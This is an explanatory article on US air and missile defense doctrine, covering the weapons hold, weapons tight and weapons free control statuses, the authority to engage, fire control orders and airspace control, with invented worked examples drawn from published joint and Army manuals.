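# Weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free: control statuses in air and missile defense

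## Who decides when air defenses may fire

Air and missile defense means shooting down aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach their targets. In the US armed forces, the crews who operate the weapons seldom decide alone when to use them, because much of the decision is made beforehand in standing orders. One such order, the weapons control status, sets the conditions under which air defense weapons may engage targets in a given area for a given time. The three statuses, from most to least restrictive, are weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free. A status applies only within a larger system of commanders, rules and permissions.

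Weapons control statuses exist because a crew that waits to be certain of a target may let a missile through to an airfield or a city, while one that fires too soon may kill the pilots of a friendly aircraft, which soldiers call fratricide. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's main joint manual on the subject, gives the example of a raid by many enemy aircraft and cruise missiles at once, perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then have to accept weaker identification, and a higher risk of friendly fire, to reduce the chance that a "leaker" gets through. The manual gives no formula for this trade-off and leaves it to the commander.

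The other main text is FM 3-01, the U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defense. The U.S. Army (2025) reissued FM 3-01 in August 2025, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* dates a new edition of the joint manual to April 6, 2023. The definitions below follow the older editions, from December 2020 and April 2017.

### A Patriot battery and its targets

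Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the Army uses against aircraft and missiles. A battery has one radar, an engagement control station and six launchers. Air defense batteries generally have 70 to 90 soldiers. The radar detects and tracks objects and guides the battery's missiles in flight. It covers a sector of the sky, so the unit must choose in advance which way to point it. A crew of three or four in the control station runs the radar and launchers remotely. Each launcher holds 4 to 16 missiles, depending on the type. Patriot's targets include airplanes, helicopters, drones and large rockets. They also include ballistic missiles, which follow an arc once their engines stop, and cruise missiles, which fly more like small airplanes. Patriot is also used against missiles that aircraft fire at the ground, including anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and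 so threaten the battery's own radar. Several batteries normally fight together under a battalion, which supervises them from its own control center.

### One track, from detection to impact

The U.S. Army divides every engagement into the same steps, called the engagement sequence. Suppose an unknown object is approaching an airfield that a Patriot battery defends.

The battery is already surveilling, which means observing the airspace systematically. Detection comes when the radar picks up something of possible military interest. The system then records and displays the object's successive positions, and from that point the object is a track. Now the crew and its computers have two separate things to settle. Classification establishes what kind of object the track is, for instance a cruise missile. Identification establishes whether it is friendly or hostile. (A further task, discrimination,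 separates real objects from decoys.)

Classifying a track by type is easily confused with identifying it as friend or enemy, and an error in classification can determine the identification. Both sides may fly the same type of airplane, so the type alone doesn't show whether an airplane is hostile. But the Army generally considers ballistic missiles hostile because of their distinct flight path. Once a track is labeled a ballistic missile, little further evidence is needed to identify it as an enemy.

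The next step is threat evaluation and weapons assignment. The battalion's control center works out which defended place the object threatens and when it will arrive, then assigns the battery best placed to stop it. The battery works out when to fire, from which launcher and with which type of missile. The "engage" step lasts from the interceptor's launch to its impact. In the last step, the crew assesses the result and decides whether to fire again. If there isn't time to assess one shot before firing another, the crew may fire two missiles almost together or a set interval apart.

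Simple physics gives a rough idea of the time available. Over a flat Earth without air resistance, a ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees toward a target at distance *R* flies for

*t* = √(2*R*/*g*),

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. For a range of 300 kilometers that comes to about four minutes. For 1,000 kilometers, the upper limit of the Army's short-range class, it comes to seven and a half. A battery near the target has only the last part of the flight to work with. If its radar first picks up the 300-kilometer missile at a distance of 100 kilometers, a little over a minute remains before impact.

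An airplane flying at 900 kilometers per hour needs nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometers. A cruise missile flying at the same speed but only 50 meters above flat ground stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is roughly 40 kilometers away, which leaves about two and a half minutes before it reaches the radar.

All these figures overstate the time for deciding, because the interceptor needs part of that time to fly and must hit the target far enough away, or high enough up, that the attack still fails. Seven minutes may still be enough for a call to a higher headquarters or a check against another sensor, but one minute leaves hardly any room for either.

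### The chain of authority

The joint force commander is the top commander in a theater of war, leads forces from several services, and approves the theater's rules of engagement. These directives state when and within what limits forces may fight, and they must fit within standing rules that the Secretary of Defense approves. A theater's rules can be specific. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a rule that restricts firing air-to-air weapons at a target beyond visual range or across an international boundary.

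For air defense, the U.S. Army sorts the rules of engagement into six categories:

- the right of self-defense
- identification criteria
- fire control orders, which are commands about one particular engagement
- weapons control statuses
- levels of control, which fix the commander or echelon that may authorize a shot
- modes of control, which fix how far a unit must ask before shooting

A control status is one of several rules that govern when a crew may fire. It sets how sure the crew must be of a target's identity, while the level of control determines whose permission the crew needs.

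The joint force commander also appoints an area air defense commander, who runs air defense for the whole theater. The post normally goes to the officer who already commands the joint air component, usually an Air Force general, because the Air Force tends to bring the most aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not reserve the post for any service, and a Navy commander may hold it in an amphibious assault. The area air defense commander normally controls the use of the airspace too, because friendly aircraft fly through the same sky that the batteries fire into.

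In a large theater, the area air defense commander may delegate part of the job to region commanders, who may in turn delegate to sector commanders. Their command posts belong to the Air Force, the Marine Corps or the Navy. The Army runs none of these posts but supplies the main land-based missile defenses, so it places air defense artillery fire control officers in them. Each officer works with a small team around the clock, next to the commander who can authorize engagements. The officer passes that commander's orders to the Army battalion or battery and advises on what Army units can and will do. A battalion that receives an order passes it to the battery, the last link in what the Army calls the kill chain.

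A commander in this chain may hold one of three kinds of authority without the others. Identification authority is the power to label an unknown contact friendly, neutral or hostile. Commit authority is the power to prepare an engagement, for example by ordering a battery to track and target an aircraft. Engagement authority is the power to decide that a target may be engaged. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a case in which the top level delegates commit authority to sector level but keeps engagement authority, so that a junior headquarters cannot accidentally widen a war.

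How far down engagement authority goes depends mostly on the target. The usual pattern in the U.S. Army manual is this:

| Target | Usual holder of engagement authority |
|---|---|
| Airplanes, helicopters, cruise missiles, larger drones | Region or sector air defense commander |
| Ballistic missiles, small drones | Army air defense battalion or a lower unit |
| Rockets, artillery shells, mortar rounds | Base defense operations center, or the firing platoon when off base |

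The pattern fits the flight times, although time is not the only reason for it. Airplanes, cruise missiles and drones can fly similar paths, and the Army says it keeps decisions about them at higher levels because they are hard to tell apart. Defense against rockets and mortar rounds is largely outside the theater chain, and the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) makes it the ground commander's responsibility. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* also allows an air base commander with the right delegated authority to defend the base with its own weapons.

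The level of command that holds engagement authority can also change during a campaign. When air attacks are few, the region or sector commander generally keeps it. Under heavy, coordinated attack, the area air defense commander may delegate decisions about cruise missiles and even manned aircraft, within a set area, to a battalion or to a battery that operates independently. According to the U.S. Army, delegation lets the defense respond faster and handle more targets, but it may increase the danger to friendly aircraft.

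Who decides also depends on the mode of control. In the centralized mode, a battery must get permission before each engagement. In the decentralized mode, the higher headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries from firing at the same target. Autonomous operations begin when a unit loses all communications with its higher headquarters. Its commander then takes full responsibility for firing, under the existing rules and the status in force. "Autonomous" here means that the unit is cut off, regardless of whether a computer or a person starts the engagement.

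### Command of the unit, control of its fires

Army officers command an Army battery, but the area air defense commander controls when it fires. According to the U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* (2016), the brigade commands, equips, trains and deploys air defense forces. Army commanders are also responsible for discipline, maintenance and their soldiers' welfare, and they cannot delegate command of the unit to another service.

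The U.S. Army attributes the split to the fact that air defenses fire into shared airspace. A battalion has its own means of identifying aircraft, but the Army says these are often not enough to recognize every kind of airspace user. Region and sector commanders have a more complete view because they also direct friendly air operations. A battery commander deciding alone would have only a partial picture of friendly traffic.

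The two manuals describe the legal form of this control differently. The Army calls it "tactical control", a limited authority to direct what a unit does within its assigned task. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that ground-based air defense units normally work in "direct support" of the air commander and remain under their own service's operational control. In practice the result is much the same, because the Joint Chiefs also give the area air defense commander authority to control engagements in real time.

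The split causes two problems. The U.S. Army concedes that it "can appear problematic", since Army commanders have the mission of defending a place but may fire only as someone else's rules and permissions allow. Its answer is unity of effort toward the joint force commander's objectives, which is more a goal than a way to achieve it. The split also makes units depend on communications. A Patriot battery by itself can receive the joint air picture over Link 16, the main military data link, but needs its battalion's control center or a portable version of it to send its own tracks back. The Army warns that without either, the battery must fall back on rules agreed beforehand, and the risk of fratricide rises.

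### The right of self-defense

A unit under attack may defend itself without permission from higher command, whatever its weapons control status. The U.S. Army treats this right as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapons control procedures. Even under weapons hold, a battery commander may fire at a missile heading for the battery.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff limit the right of self-defense to cases of a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They also call it an obligation, and extend it to defending other US forces nearby. The force must be proportional, meaning enough to respond decisively and no more. A unit should try to calm the situation first if time and circumstances permit, which they rarely do when a missile is a minute away.

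Self-defense also depends on identifying the incoming object. The U.S. Army calls anti-radiation missiles an urgent self-defense threat to an air defense unit's radars, and notes that their flight path can resemble that of a ballistic missile or an airplane. Patriot's software uses special logic to identify them, based partly on settings that operators choose in advance. A crew that fires to save its own radar may therefore be relying on a computer's classification, and if that classification is wrong, the crew could shoot down an aircraft it mistook for a missile.

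## What weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free permit

The targets a crew may shoot at depend on the weapons control status in force, except in self-defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define each status in a sentence, and the U.S. Army uses almost the same words. "ROE" stands for rules of engagement.

- Weapons hold, the most restrictive status: a unit may fire only in self-defense or "when ordered by proper higher authority."
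- Weapons tight, the normal status: a unit may fire only at targets "identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE."
- Weapons free, the least restrictive status: any target that is "not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE may be engaged."

Under weapons tight, a crew may fire only if there is evidence that a track is hostile, whereas under weapons free it may fire unless there is evidence that the track is friendly. A crew with no evidence either way may therefore fire under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Under weapons hold, a crew may not fire even on a track that everyone agrees is hostile until the track attacks or a higher commander orders the shot.

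Tracks are usually labeled friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. "Unknown" means that someone has evaluated the track but hasn't managed to identify it. Leaving aside self-defense, direct orders and any extra limits in the rules of engagement, a crew may fire only at hostile tracks under weapons tight, and may also fire at unknown and neutral tracks under weapons free.

Suppose 200 friendly aircraft cross a defended area in a day and 2 percent of them, or four, fail to identify themselves. Ten enemy aircraft also come, and the defenders can identify only seven of them as hostile. Under weapons tight, crews may fire at those seven and at no friendly aircraft, and three enemy aircraft get through. Under weapons free, they may fire at all ten enemy aircraft and at four of their own. Whether weapons free is the better choice depends on what the three unidentified enemy aircraft could hit.

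The result also depends on the hostile criteria, the listed conditions for declaring a track hostile. In the U.S. Army's examples, an airplane or helicopter may count as hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in position for one, or fails to give the proper friendly identification code. A drone may count as hostile if it is watching friendly forces.

If a theater treats a missing code alone as enough to declare an aircraft hostile, all seven unidentified aircraft in the invented case count as hostile, including the four friendly ones. Crews may then fire at the same 14 aircraft under weapons tight as under weapons free. One can therefore tell little about how careful a defense is from its weapons tight status without also knowing the hostile criteria. Weapons tight also does not protect a friendly aircraft that someone has wrongly labeled hostile.

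### Five tracks under each status

The table below applies the definitions to five tracks. One track does not reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. "Yes" means only that the status allows the shot, and the crew may still need permission from a higher headquarters.

| Track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
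|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified as friendly | No | No | No |
| Unknown aircraft that does not answer IFF | Only if ordered | No, unless silence meets the hostile criteria | Yes |
| Aircraft that meets the hostile criteria | Only if ordered | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown object attacking the unit | Yes, in self-defense | Yes, in self-defense | Yes, in self-defense |
| Airliner identified as neutral | No | No | Yes by the bare definition, no if the rules of engagement protect neutral aircraft |

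Even the first row has an exception. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it, whether it is "friend or foe".

The word "positively" in that row is also a problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive identification, which rests on physical evidence such as a transponder reply or a visual sighting, from procedural identification, which rests on whether an aircraft keeps to agreed routes and altitudes. A friendly pilot with a broken transponder who stays in the assigned corridor is identified as a friend only by procedure. Read literally, weapons free would allow a crew to shoot that pilot down. Commanders presumably create corridors to prevent this, so the rules of engagement need to make clear that crews must respect them under weapons free as well.

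The "yes" under weapons tight for an aircraft that meets the hostile criteria assumes that someone with identification authority has applied those criteria. According to the U.S. Army, the highest headquarters able to manage the engagements normally keeps that authority, although short-range units often receive it. A Patriot crew with good evidence that an aircraft is hostile may therefore still have to wait for a higher headquarters to label it.

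### The airliner under weapons free

Weapons free exempts friendly tracks but not neutral ones. Taken alone, the definition would let a crew fire at an aircraft it knows to be a passenger jet.

Whether "in accordance with current ROE" prevents this depends on whether it modifies "identified" or "may be engaged", and the grammar allows both. If it modifies "identified", it only requires crews to use approved methods when deciding who is a friend, and the airliner may still be engaged. If it modifies "may be engaged", the shot itself must comply with the rules of engagement, including any that protect neutral aircraft.

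The rest of the doctrine strongly favors applying the phrase to the shot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a weapons control status as something a commander declares "based on the rules of engagement", so it is hard to see how a status could permit what those rules forbid. The rules must comply with the law of war, which prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that civilian aircraft, even those that an adversary operates, may use international air corridors until the responsible authority closes the route and notifies pilots. Commanders must make sure that the rules of engagement, the air defense plan and the airspace control plan agree on this. These provisions would make little sense if a weapons free order canceled them.

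The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the word "target" loosely. Their glossary describes an unknown as "an unidentified target", which suggests that a target can be any object on the screen. The definition may therefore cover a known airliner, though one could argue that such an aircraft is never a target.

A neutral aircraft is in more danger from a missing label than from an ambiguous definition. Suppose a sector headquarters has matched a track to an airliner's flight plan, but the battery's display still shows it as unknown. Under weapons free, the crew may fire. Under weapons tight, the missing label would do no harm unless the hostile criteria counted silence as hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell units to use every opportunity, within the time available, to resolve doubts about a track before firing. That helps when there are several minutes to spare, but a commander who wants weapons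 free in airspace that airliners still use would do better to have the routes closed first.

### Who sets a status, and where it applies

The area air defense commander sets the statuses for the whole joint force and can delegate this authority to subordinate commanders. The U.S. Air Force treats the statuses, air defense warnings and fire control orders as three tools for managing an air battle, and it allows all three to be delegated down to the tactical level.

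A weapons control status applies to fighter aircraft and ground weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff explicitly include small arms. A machine gunner who sees a helicopter approaching is subject to it, just as a Patriot crew is.

Several statuses can be in force at once. The U.S. Army lets commanders set them by weapon system, by volume of airspace or by type of aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow one status for ballistic missiles and another for "air-breathing" threats, meaning airplanes, helicopters, drones and cruise missiles. Drones can also have their own status. A sector commander might order weapons tight for Patriot batteries against aircraft and weapons free against ballistic missiles. The same commander might order weapons hold for short-range launchers beside a runway, because friendly airplanes pass low overhead all day.

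The choice between weapons tight and weapons free may matter less than it seems against ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile generally counts as hostile from its flight path alone, so a crew can usually fire at one under either status. Weapons tight therefore offers little protection to the pilot of an airplane that a person or system has misclassified as a ballistic missile.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also describe weapons free zones, which commanders may set up around key government facilities while weapons tight or weapons hold applies elsewhere. Their definition excludes air bases, probably because friendly aircraft are always arriving and leaving there.

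A weapons free zone is different from a missile engagement zone, where surface-to-air missiles normally have responsibility for engaging threats. In a fighter engagement zone, fighters have that responsibility, and in a joint engagement zone, missiles and fighters operate together. None of these engagement zones changes how much a crew must know about a track before firing, so a Patriot crew inside a missile engagement zone still follows the weapons control status in force.

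US forces generally send changes of status by voice and tactical chat, not over the data links that carry tracks between units. A battery's screen can therefore show an up-to-date air picture while its crew is working under an old status. If a message reaches one battery but not its neighbor, the two may treat the same unknown aircraft differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask planners to write down in advance how units will receive these changes.

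### Differences in wording between forces

The three statuses are much the same across the US services and NATO, but the wording varies. NATO's glossary has long used "recognized" where current US joint doctrine uses "identified". The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the older word in their definition of a weapons free zone, where crews may fire at any target "not positively recognized as friendly". Their glossary defines recognition as a determination "by any means", while positive identification requires particular kinds of physical evidence. Taken literally, these definitions could make it easier for an aircraft to count as a friend inside a weapons free zone than under weapons free in general, though probably nobody intended that.

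Naval forces often say "weapons safe" for weapons hold. The phrase is harder to confuse with "hold fire", which is an order about a single engagement. The US services also share a list of brevity words, which are radio code words with fixed meanings. In that list, weapons tight requires a target to be positively identified as hostile, while weapons free covers anything not identified as friendly. The joint definitions attach "positively" to weapons free instead. The list's wording therefore makes tight a little stricter and free a little less dangerous to friendly forces that are following the agreed procedures.

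Shared manuals limit how much the services can differ. The Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force each publish *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023) under their own number. The manual comes from ALSSA, an organization that writes manuals for several services at once.

Control statuses are harder to use in a coalition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that "subtle differences" may exist in how forces authorize the use of weapons and in the words they use for it, so a US crew can't assume that an allied officer who says "weapons free" has the same exceptions in mind. The Joint Chiefs want partners to agree on terms, write them down and, if possible, rehearse them before a real engagement. US units under a coalition commander follow the coalition's doctrine where the United States has ratified it. Where it hasn't, US commanders evaluate the doctrine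 and follow it if it applies and is consistent with US law and policy.

### Orders about a single engagement

A weapons control status is a standing condition that covers every track in an area, while a fire control order concerns one engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list three primary fire control orders: engage, cease fire and hold fire. The U.S. Army adds the orders cover and engage hold. Engage hold stops a system in automatic mode from engaging a specified target by itself.

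| Order | What the unit does | What happens to missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Attacks the designated target | They continue |
| Cover | Gets ready to engage the target, and reports that it is tracking and ready to fire | The order does not affect them |
| Cease fire | Stops the firing sequence against the target, but may keep tracking it | They continue |
| Hold fire | Stops firing at once | The unit keeps them from intercepting, if it technically can |

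The Army normally uses "cease fire" to keep two weapons from engaging the same track. The target is still hostile, so there is no reason to stop a missile already in flight. "Hold fire" is an emergency order, mainly for protecting friendly and neutral aircraft, so stopping any missile in flight becomes the most urgent task.

"Cover" means that the unit prepares to fire but does not yet have permission. It is useful when another battery is already shooting at the target, or when a track is not yet a serious threat. "Engage" can be either an order or a permission, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that it "directs or authorizes" the unit to fire.

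"Weapons hold" and "hold fire" are dangerously easy to confuse. If a battery has launched a missile at an airplane and headquarters then discovers that the airplane is friendly, the correct order is "hold fire", which requires the crew to stop the missile if the system allows it. If headquarters says "weapons hold" instead, the crew may refrain from firing again but let the first missile continue toward the airplane.

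A fire control order can override the weapons control status for a particular track. Under weapons hold, a proper order to engage lets a crew take a shot it could not have taken on its own. Under weapons free, a hold fire order protects a track the crew could otherwise have attacked. The status still applies to every other track in the area.

### Warnings and alert states

An air defense warning describes how likely an attack is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use three colors. White means an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress. The area air defense commander sets the basic level, which may differ for aircraft and ballistic missiles. Region and sector commanders may issue a higher warning for their own areas, but not a lower one.

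A red warning does not by itself put units under weapons free. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a change of warning should prompt commanders to consider several actions, including changing the status, moving units, launching aircraft that are on alert and reducing radio and radar emissions, but it should not automatically lead to any specific one. Commanders may have good reason to leave the status unchanged. If enemy aircraft follow a friendly strike force back to its base, for example, an attack is imminent, but weapons free could put the returning friendly aircraft in more danger than the enemy does.

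Alert states describe how ready a unit is. The U.S. Army uses them to set how many people must be on duty, how the equipment must be configured, whether the radar should be transmitting and what the unit needs to be ready to fire. The senior air defense artillery commander decides on them in coordination with the area air defense commander and the region or sector commander. A lower alert state gives a unit time for maintenance and training.

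Joint planners also use weapons readiness states, which normally state how many weapons can be ready within a given number of minutes, such as four launchers within five minutes. Radars have readiness states too, measured in minutes until they can transmit. Before a war, a host country or the risk of interference may limit when a unit can switch its radar on.

A battery's readiness is separate from its permission to fire. A battery at its highest alert state, with its crew at the controls, may be under weapons hold and allowed to shoot at very little. Even under weapons free, a battery can't shoot at anything while its radar is in pieces for maintenance.

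### Levels and modes of control

The level of control, which determines who may approve a shot, can vary with the weapon as well as the target. In one example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, short-range units decide for themselves whether to fire at cruise missiles and drones. The Army usually makes decisions about cruise missiles at a much higher level. The weapons involved probably explain the difference, because a short-range unit may see a cruise missile only seconds before it passes.

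Commanders use centralized control, in which a battery must ask permission before each shot, to reduce the chance of hitting friendly aircraft. They use decentralized control, in which a higher headquarters intervenes only when necessary, to make a battery more likely to engage a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call decentralized control the normal mode for air defense, but also write that centralized control is normal for engaging aircraft. Commanders most want to keep the decision to engage when the target is an aircraft, because friendly aircraft are nearby and there is more time, which may explain the apparent inconsistency.

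Weapons hold and centralized control can both leave a crew waiting for an order, but centralized control doesn't change the standard of identification. Under weapons tight and centralized control, a battery with a hostile track is supposed to ask higher headquarters for permission to fire, and the headquarters expects such requests. Weapons hold rules out nearly every target, so a crew can't fire on a track just because it is hostile, even under decentralized control, when it doesn't need to ask permission.

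A status matters more in practice for some weapons than for others. According to the U.S. Army, Patriot crews typically engage aircraft only after receiving an engagement order by voice or data link. Crews of the Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range Stinger missiles, more commonly identify an aircraft by eye and then act on the status in force. A headquarters can still catch a Patriot crew's mistake before launch, but an Avenger crew's only safeguards may be the status and its own identification of the aircraft.

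The President grants weapons release authority, which covers the use of ground-based interceptors against ballistic missiles aimed at the United States. It is separate from the weapons control statuses, despite the similar name.

### What happens to a status when communications fail

A battery in autonomous operations has lost voice, data link and chat with its higher headquarters, and still follows the last status and orders it received. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff also write that fighters may intercept targets "autonomously", which means only that the pilots act without a controller directing them.)

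If a battery under weapons hold loses contact with higher command, it can fire only in self-defense or on an order it has already received. A battery that loses contact under weapons tight can fire only at tracks it can identify as hostile using its own sensors and the criteria it already has.

Weapons free is the worst status in which to lose contact. A battery normally relies on other units to identify many of the aircraft on its screen. Without their help, more friendly aircraft become unknowns, which the crew may fire at under weapons free. The headquarters may also have returned to weapons tight without being able to tell the battery. This is a good reason to give every period of weapons free a definite end time, so that a unit out of contact knows when the permission runs out.

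### Weapons free under centralized control

The definition of weapons free covers which targets a crew may engage, but not who decides on each engagement. A crew under weapons free therefore can't always fire as it likes, because a commander can combine the status with centralized control, as in the following invented case.

Intelligence officers expect a cruise missile raid on a port between 4 and 6 in the morning. The sector commander, who has authority to set statuses, declares weapons free for the Patriot batteries in a block of airspace near the port for those two hours. Some friendly fighters are due to return through the same airspace, so the commander keeps engagement authority by leaving the batteries in centralized mode.

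At 4:30 a battery detects an aircraft 100 kilometers away, flying toward the port at 900 kilometers per hour. The aircraft does not answer IFF and nobody has identified it. Because the battery is under weapons free, the aircraft is already an eligible target, and the crew asks for permission to fire. Under weapons tight, the crew would have to wait for evidence that the aircraft was hostile, unless failing to answer IFF was enough to meet the hostile criteria.

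The request reaches the sector command post, where staff compare the track with the flights due back. One fighter has reported electrical damage and should be near that position. The commander refuses permission, and the battery keeps tracking the aircraft without firing.

Ten minutes later the battery reports another unknown aircraft on a similar course. It matches no friendly or civilian flight. The commander orders the battery to engage, although nobody has shown that the aircraft is hostile. The battery still had to ask, but weapons free allowed the commander to approve the engagement because nothing indicated that the aircraft was friendly. Under weapons tight, someone with identification authority would first have had to find that it met the hostile criteria.

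If the batteries had been in decentralized mode, the crew could have fired at the damaged fighter without asking permission. The sector staff could have saved it only by noticing the mistake and sending a hold fire order in time. The same danger would arise if the battery lost all communications. If the second track had been a missile diving at the battery's radar, the crew could have fired at once in self-defense in either mode.

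Asking permission takes time, which becomes a problem when many targets arrive together. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds and the sector commander can handle only one at a time. Requests for twelve airplanes would take four minutes, which may be acceptable if the airplanes are nearly seven minutes away. With low-flying cruise missiles, the battery might have only two and a half minutes. The commander could then answer seven requests before the missiles arrived, and fewer in practice, because the interceptors also need time to fly.

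Without changing the control status, the commander could switch the batteries to the decentralized mode or delegate engagement authority for cruise missiles to the battalion. Either step would let the batteries fire sooner but would also remove or weaken the check that saved the damaged fighter.

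## Positive and procedural control of the air, and how aircraft are identified

In the hypothetical raid on the port, the sector commander spared a damaged fighter because the staff knew which flights were due back and roughly where they should be. That knowledge comes from airspace control, which organizes who may fly where and when.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) describes two methods. Under positive control, an authorized agency identifies, tracks and directs aircraft electronically. Under procedural control, aircraft follow orders and procedures that commanders have agreed and published beforehand. Procedural control is roughly like drivers keeping to their side of the road and stopping at red lights, and positive control is like a police officer waving cars through a junction.

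### What each method needs

Positive control requires that controllers be able to locate and identify the aircraft and talk to the pilots continuously. This takes radars, identification equipment, data links, radios and computers that process tracks. The controllers may work in a ground station, on a ship or aboard an AWACS, an aircraft with a large surveillance radar.

Procedural control needs much less equipment but a lot of paperwork. The airspace control authority, who is usually also the area air defense commander, writes the general procedures into an airspace control plan for the joint force commander to approve. An airspace control order, normally issued daily, puts the plan into effect by stating which routes and zones are active, at what altitudes and during which hours. Pilots also receive an air tasking order, which lists the missions, and special instructions, which may include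 rules of engagement and criteria for identifying aircraft.

The order can activate many kinds of route and zone. These matter most to air defense crews:

- An air corridor is a route for friendly aircraft, meant to keep friendly forces from firing on them.
- A minimum-risk route is a temporary corridor for fast airplanes crossing the combat zone. It has the fewest known hazards, which doesn't make it safe.
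- A safe lane connects an air base to a nearby corridor.
- A coordination level is an altitude below which airplanes normally do not fly, so that helicopters can use the space.
- A restricted operations zone reserves airspace for one activity, such as refueling or drone flights.
- A base defense zone covers the reach of the short-range weapons around an air base, and has its own procedures for entry, exit and electronic identification.

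Most theaters use positive and procedural control at the same time. According to the U.S. Air Force, the mix in a given airspace normally depends on what the controlling organization can do.

### How many aircraft each method can handle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff rank the methods by the resources they need and the risk they carry. Uncontrolled airspace needs almost no resources but carries the most risk. Standing corridors and zones reduce the risk somewhat, and full positive control reduces it most but takes the most people and equipment. Ideally, controllers would have the whole area under positive control, but mountains and equipment shortages often prevent this. Procedural control works well where there is little traffic or no radar coverage.

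Heavy traffic creates a problem for both methods. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) notes that controllers may be unable to apply positive control reliably to every user at once, and may have to prioritize some and leave others to follow published procedures. Neither manual gives the number of aircraft at which this happens. ALSSA's *Airspace Control* (2023) covers selected topics in more detail, but only authorized readers can obtain it.

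To illustrate the possible limits with invented figures, suppose pilots following a timetable reach the entrance to a corridor up to two minutes early or late. Planners must then leave at least four minutes between aircraft to keep them in order. If they leave five, 12 aircraft an hour can pass at each altitude.

A controller with radar can correct errors as they arise, and might send aircraft through one minute apart, or 60 an hour. If each aircraft spends ten minutes in the controller's area and uses one minute of radio time, that flow puts ten aircraft in the area and fills the frequency. Positive control therefore gets more traffic through the same airspace than procedural control, until the controller or the frequency is saturated. To handle more traffic, commanders then need another controller and another frequency. Under procedural control, they can open a second corridor if there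 is room for one.

### How each method fails

Positive control depends on electronics and fails when they fail. An enemy can jam the radios, attack the computers or destroy the radars, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the control system to be a prime target. Friendly jamming can cause similar disruption if nobody coordinates it with the controllers. Plans for positive control must therefore include a way to switch to procedural control, with standing corridors as the backup.

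The changeover is risky. Controllers may have sent aircraft outside the corridors to save time or avoid weather. If the radios then fail, those aircraft are in places no published procedure covers.

Positive control also can't cover everything that flies. NATO notes that friendly cruise missiles are fast, maneuverable and hard for surveillance radars to track. Because controllers can't rely on tracking them, planners use corridors, closed zones and launch times to keep these missiles apart from other traffic.

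Procedural control is less vulnerable to jamming, but it depends on everyone having the same current information. Commanders may change the airspace control order several times on a busy day, and each change must reach every pilot and battery. This is harder in coalitions because some of the information is secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say planners may need to release several versions of the documents on different networks, which creates more chances for one ally to miss a change.

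Failures of procedural control can also be harder to notice than failures of positive control. A controller knows at once when a radar screen goes blank, but when a pilot is still following yesterday's corridor, both the pilot and the battery crew watching the unexplained track approach think everything is in order.

Planners could reduce some of these risks with more elaborate routes, but pilots have to remember them under stress, and long detours delay missions. Wide corridors are easier to follow but give an enemy more room to get through. The Joint Chiefs ask for procedures that are simple for both pilots and missile crews, and for corridors that do not unduly restrain the missiles.

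### One fighter's flight home

Suppose a fighter is returning from a strike to a base behind a missile engagement zone that Patriot batteries cover. The day's airspace control order has opened a return corridor through the zone from 4:00 to 5:00 p.m. The corridor is 10 kilometers wide and lies between 5,000 and 6,000 meters in altitude. The order also sets a line at which returning pilots must turn their identification transponders back on, since they turned them off on the way out to avoid revealing themselves.

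Under positive control, the pilot radios a controller at an agreed contact point. The controller finds a track at the position the pilot reports, sends the aircraft an electronic challenge, receives a valid reply and labels the track friendly. A data link carries the label to the Patriot battalion and its batteries.

If a thunderstorm blocks a fighter's corridor, the controller gives the pilot a heading around the storm and tells the air defense artillery fire control officer in the command post, who alerts the battalion. The fighter can then cross the missile engagement zone well outside any corridor, and the battery crews do not fire on it because they know which aircraft it is.

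Now suppose controllers have no radar coverage on this route, so the flight depends on procedural control. The pilot studies the order before takeoff. At the line, the pilot switches on the transponder, then enters the corridor at the right altitude and time. A battery crew sees the track, compares it with the corridor and treats it as friendly. From the inner end of the corridor, the pilot follows a safe lane to the base, and nobody needs to speak to the pilot at any point in the flight.

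The thunderstorm is a much bigger problem here because the pilot can either fly into it or leave the corridor without being able to explain why. At 900 kilometers per hour, a turn of 15 degrees takes the fighter from the middle of the corridor to its edge in less than 80 seconds.

A delay can be just as dangerous. A fighter that has to wait for a tanker aircraft and arrives at 5:10 may be in a closed corridor even though it is on the right route at the right altitude.

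The Joint Chiefs of Staff say an airspace control plan should consider emergency procedures, including procedures for faulty identification equipment. They also mention identification maneuvers, which are turns or other movements a pilot makes to show who is flying. These help only if the battery crew knows the maneuver and is watching.

The type of engagement zone would also affect the fighter's chances. In a joint engagement zone, which missiles and fighters share, everyone must be able to tell friendly, neutral and enemy aircraft apart. If they can't, the Joint Chiefs recommend separate zones.

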